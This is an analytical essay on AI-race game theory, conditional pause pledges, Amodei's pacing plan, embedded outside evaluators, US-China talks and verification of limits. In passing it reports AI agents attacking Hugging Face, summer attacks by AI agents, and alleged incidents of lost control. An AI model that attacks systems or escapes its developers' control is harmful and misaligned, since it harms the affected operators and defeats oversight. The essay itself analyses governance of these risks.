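Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. It argues that everyone may be safer if all developers slow down together, but any developer that slows down alone risks defeat. That reasoning also fits an assurance game, in which each side would rather stop if it were sure the other would too.

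Suppose that two developers each choose whether to race or stop. The invented scores below show how much one of them values each result.

| Result for the developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 4 |
| It races and its rival stops | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It stops and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

Stopping alone is the worst result for a developer in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, so its refusal to stop first doesn't show which game it is in. But if it knew that its rival had stopped, it would race in the prisoner's dilemma and stop too in the assurance game.

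Opponents therefore need to ask for different things in the two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to punish racing. Inspections alone are not enough, because a developer that was certain its rival had stopped would still race. With these scores, a penalty of more than 1 point for racing, applied to both developers, makes stopping the better choice for each whatever the other does. In an assurance game, each developer mainly needs a reason to trust the other to stop. It should stop if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will.

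Pressure at home can lower that threshold even when it is too weak to make a developer stop alone. If protests and lawsuits take half a point off the value of racing, the developer in the assurance game should stop once the chance passes 25%, which makes an agreement easier to reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing still scores half a point more than stopping after the same reduction, so competition cancels pressure this weak.

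Some developers may not fit either game. A company that expects great benefits from AI and thinks it can manage the dangers may prefer racing over a joint halt. Its rivals' promises to stop would then not change its decision.

### How pressure at home affects a negotiator

The political scientist Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. A leader bargains with foreign governments while also bargaining with the legislators, parties and interest groups at home whose consent a deal needs. Putnam calls the range of deals that would win this consent a "win-set", and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. The American and Soviet win-sets did not overlap in the talks on a complete nuclear test ban, because Kennedy, who needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, wanted more inspections than Khrushchev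 would accept.

A narrow win-set makes a deal less likely, but it can improve the terms for the side that has it. Putnam takes this point from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which argues that a negotiator who visibly cannot give way may force the other side to do so. A president who can show that the Senate will reject any AI treaty without inspectors in data centers is more likely to get the inspectors than one who is free to sign anything. This works only if the other government believes the constraint is real. If its leader is equally constrained in the opposite direction, the talks fail.

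Opponents of AI often apply pressure that gives rival countries less reason to accept limits. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. In the statement quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, she set no condition about other countries. If China's leaders thought American voters were about to win such a pause, they could wait for it and offer nothing in return. Nixon complained that the antiwar movement had a similar effect. In 1983 the Soviet government could hope that European protesters would keep the American missiles out without an INF Treaty.

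Public pressure is more useful to a negotiator when voters demand a deal but would reject one without proper checks. The leader then has a reason to start talks and an excuse to hold out for inspections. This assumes the leader wants an agreement; a president who doesn't can cite the rival as a reason to refuse voters' demands.

### A promise to pause if everyone else does

Stop the AI Race wrote its demand with in mind the objection that a lab that paused would fall behind its rivals. It asked company heads to promise a pause that would apply only "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same", as Financial Express quoted from the group's website. Before the July march, the organiser, Trazzi, said that the condition covered China too. No lab would have to stop first, so the demand suits an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do.

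Besides Hassabis's answer in January, the campaign could point to an encouraging remark by Amodei. According to its event page, quoted by SFist (2026), he said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. The page also cites OpenAI's 2018 charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. But OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is, so it can always decide that the condition hasn't been met.

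These answers are weak evidence that developers are in an assurance game. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by saying it would stop if others did, since the statement would not bind it and might persuade a rival to stop. A signed pledge with a penalty for breaking it would be stronger evidence, but no chief executive has offered one.

exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) quotes Trazzi as saying that once everyone agrees to the conditional pause, "we can enforce this". He does not explain how in the quoted remark, and in a prisoner's dilemma the promise would fail without enforcement. The condition is also politically weak because, if it includes every Chinese developer, an American chief executive could accept it and expect never to have to pause.

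Employees could also make a conditional promise. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that staff pledge to stop work on making models more capable for at least *K* months, provided that at least *N* employees at each frontier developer internationally sign too. Unlike a company's promise, this pledge would threaten to withhold work that developers need, and no employee would have to walk out alone. But it is only a proposal, and its first step is a survey to find out whether anyone would sign. Researchers in China, where independent strikes are risky, would probably find it hardest to join.

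### The staff letter and Amodei's plan

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed a much milder letter, *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*. They warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that society might need "the option to buy time". They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

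The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. In the Project Maven petition, Google's staff opposed something their managers wanted, but in this letter employees and managers together asked the government to act, and nobody threatened to resign if their company refused to slow down.

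The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects the main criticisms of the letter. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American developers paced themselves. Others suspected the big companies of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Sinofsky's complaint applies to the executives who signed, but much less to a junior engineer, who can't stop a training run. It also doesn't address the letter's central claim, that stopping alone would let someone else take the lead. According to Fortune (2026), developers wanted neutral, government-backed checks that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

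In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan for slower progress. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group might do. His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
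2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the problems of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The second step may need government help, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to produce less. Amodei also argued that China must not overtake the United States during a slowdown. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* says he backed restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against the theft of models.

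Export restrictions make it easier for American developers to slow down, because a larger lead leaves more room for delay. They may also make an agreement with China harder to reach, because a country already trying to hold China back would be asking its leaders to accept terms that kept them behind.

Other executives differed on what slowing down should involve. Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would resemble moving nuclear tests underground. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told the *New York Times* that summer that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values".

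In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was about competition, the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but he also cited the technology's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely.

The AI blogger Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. This is the right question because the answer would show whether Anthropic prefers a joint halt to a race. If Amodei would still say no, a treaty that bound China would remove only one of his three objections. He may well prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but a race to a joint halt. He would then support campaigners' demand for a slowdown and oppose their demand for a halt, even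 though he faced the same rivals in both cases.

### What the evaluators can see

By early December, developers had made more progress on outside evaluators than on any other part of Amodei's plan. Anthropic announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work inside the company. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. The terms differ between evaluators, even those working with the same company.

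| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Broadly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, records and data; OpenAI chooses which staff they may talk to |
| Publication | No prior approval, with limited redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information |

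CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes METR's access in detail. SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic's work, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Altman had promised on 12 September to match Anthropic. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's arrangements but concludes that they do not meet that promise. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

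The other agreements are even narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve individual members of the teams that assess it. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article lists come largely from the companies' own announcements.

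Evaluators with full access would still struggle with the amount of material. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

It is unclear how much outside pressure influenced OpenAI's decision. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, and California sued the company around that time over 80 alleged incidents of lost control. But ITPro's evidence is OpenAI's statement that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, which is voluntary. OpenAI more likely acted because of a mixture of legal risk, Anthropic's example and Altman's public promise. If Anthropic's example did matter, competition between developers can sometimes spread a limit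 as well as undermine one, at least when the limit does little to hinder them.

The other companies had mostly agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House said on 3 December that the accord's signatories would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. None of these arrangements gives an outsider the power to stop a training run. Developers also had not announced a joint limit on the pace of progress, the second step in Amodei's plan.

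### Washington and Beijing

In November, President Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his term for AI. He called the technology almost completely good but said people had to watch it and be careful. He spoke after his party had lost both houses of Congress, so the election had not changed his public position.

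He has nevertheless agreed to talk to China. After a September summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

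After Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency said Xi had proposed working together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to VOA, no written statement included the military understanding. It is broader than Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House did include that agreement in its published account of their meeting.

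Neither the talks nor the understanding limits what anyone may train. An incident channel could still be useful in an assurance game, because each government would learn about some of the other's failures and whether it reports them honestly. Leaders can also use such a channel to answer public worry while leaving the race unchanged. The timing, five weeks before the American midterms, is consistent with that motive, but also with alarm at the summer's attacks by AI agents.

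### Pressure inside China

People who raise the competition objection usually assume that China's developers face less opposition than American ones. The available evidence on public opinion supports this. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos questioned people online, which in China leaves out many poorer and rural people, and some respondents may have been careful about what they said. These problems could not easily explain a gap of 44 points.

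People in China who do object have little leverage. In Wuhan in 2024, a taxi company whose drivers were losing income asked the authorities to restrict Baidu's driverless taxis, but the service continued. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring people together to act. A march like the one on OpenAI's offices would therefore be difficult to organise in China, regardless of public opinion.

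Mass protest can still coincide with a change of policy. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against strict COVID-19 controls, and the government dropped most of them within weeks. The virus was already spreading too fast to contain and the economy was suffering, so the protests may only have brought the change forward. People were also protesting a policy that confined them to their homes, and AI has had no comparable effect on most Chinese households.

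Experts have better access to the leadership. Andrew Yao (a winner of computing's highest award), Ya-Qin Zhang (a former president of Baidu) and Xue Lan (who has chaired a government advisory committee on AI) co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, with Western researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton. They argued that governments should be ready to halt the development of models with worrying capabilities. The three can make this case to officials, but there is no public sign that they have threatened to withhold their work, and outsiders can't easily tell whether officials follow their advice.

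If China's leaders wanted to limit AI, they would need less pressure to do it than an elected government would. China already requires companies to register public chatbots, and no court or rival party is likely to block a stricter rule. American campaigners can't count on a matching movement in China, but they may not need one if Xi Jinping has his own reasons to fear losing control of AI. They would still need some way of knowing that a Chinese limit was real.

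### What would make a conditional pledge bind

Barnett argues that states will accept lasting restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are doing the same, which requires verification. His proposed agreement would prohibit training above a set amount of computation, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers and let each side check the other's compliance. There is a precedent in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But governments may refuse to let a rival into military data centers. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, they could switch chips off and let inspectors confirm that they had no power, though this would also end any income from using them.

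Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI could give American developers some of this assurance about one another. They would do little to reassure the Chinese government, which has no reason to trust an American nonprofit, and they have no access to Chinese developers.

A conditional pledge also needs a clear rule for when it takes effect. "Every other major lab" leaves unclear which companies count, whether a company that trains a slightly smaller model has paused, and who decides. If the rule requires every lab to join, any one of them can block the pledge. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and thirty years later several of them, including the United States and China, still haven't. The Paris climate agreement needed only 55 countries that together produced 55% of the world's emissions, and it took effect within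 a year. A pledge among AI developers could similarly take effect once companies that control most of the world's AI chips have agreed, with a set date for them all to stop. Companies outside the pledge would gain some ground, so the threshold would have to be high enough to keep that risk tolerable.

The third requirement is a penalty, and the Paris agreement is a poor model for it because countries that miss their targets face none. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty has to exceed 1 point to stop a developer from racing, or 2 points if inspectors catch only half of all violations. Developers could write the penalty into contracts with each other, if antitrust law allowed it, or make their promises to officials who can sue to enforce them, as OpenAI did over its restructuring.

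Governments would find it harder to punish each other. Barnett thinks an international agreement needs credible consequences, including, in extreme cases, military force to disrupt a violator's AI development. He admits leaders may be unwilling to commit to this, but expects those worried enough to restrain their own developers would also be worried enough to act against violators.

Cutting off the supply of chips would be a less dangerous penalty, but the United States has already used part of it against China by restricting sales of the most advanced chips. It could instead offer to relax the restrictions in return for inspections, and restore them if China broke the agreement. Amodei's plan would rule out that offer, because he wants the restrictions to stay in place while the two governments negotiate.
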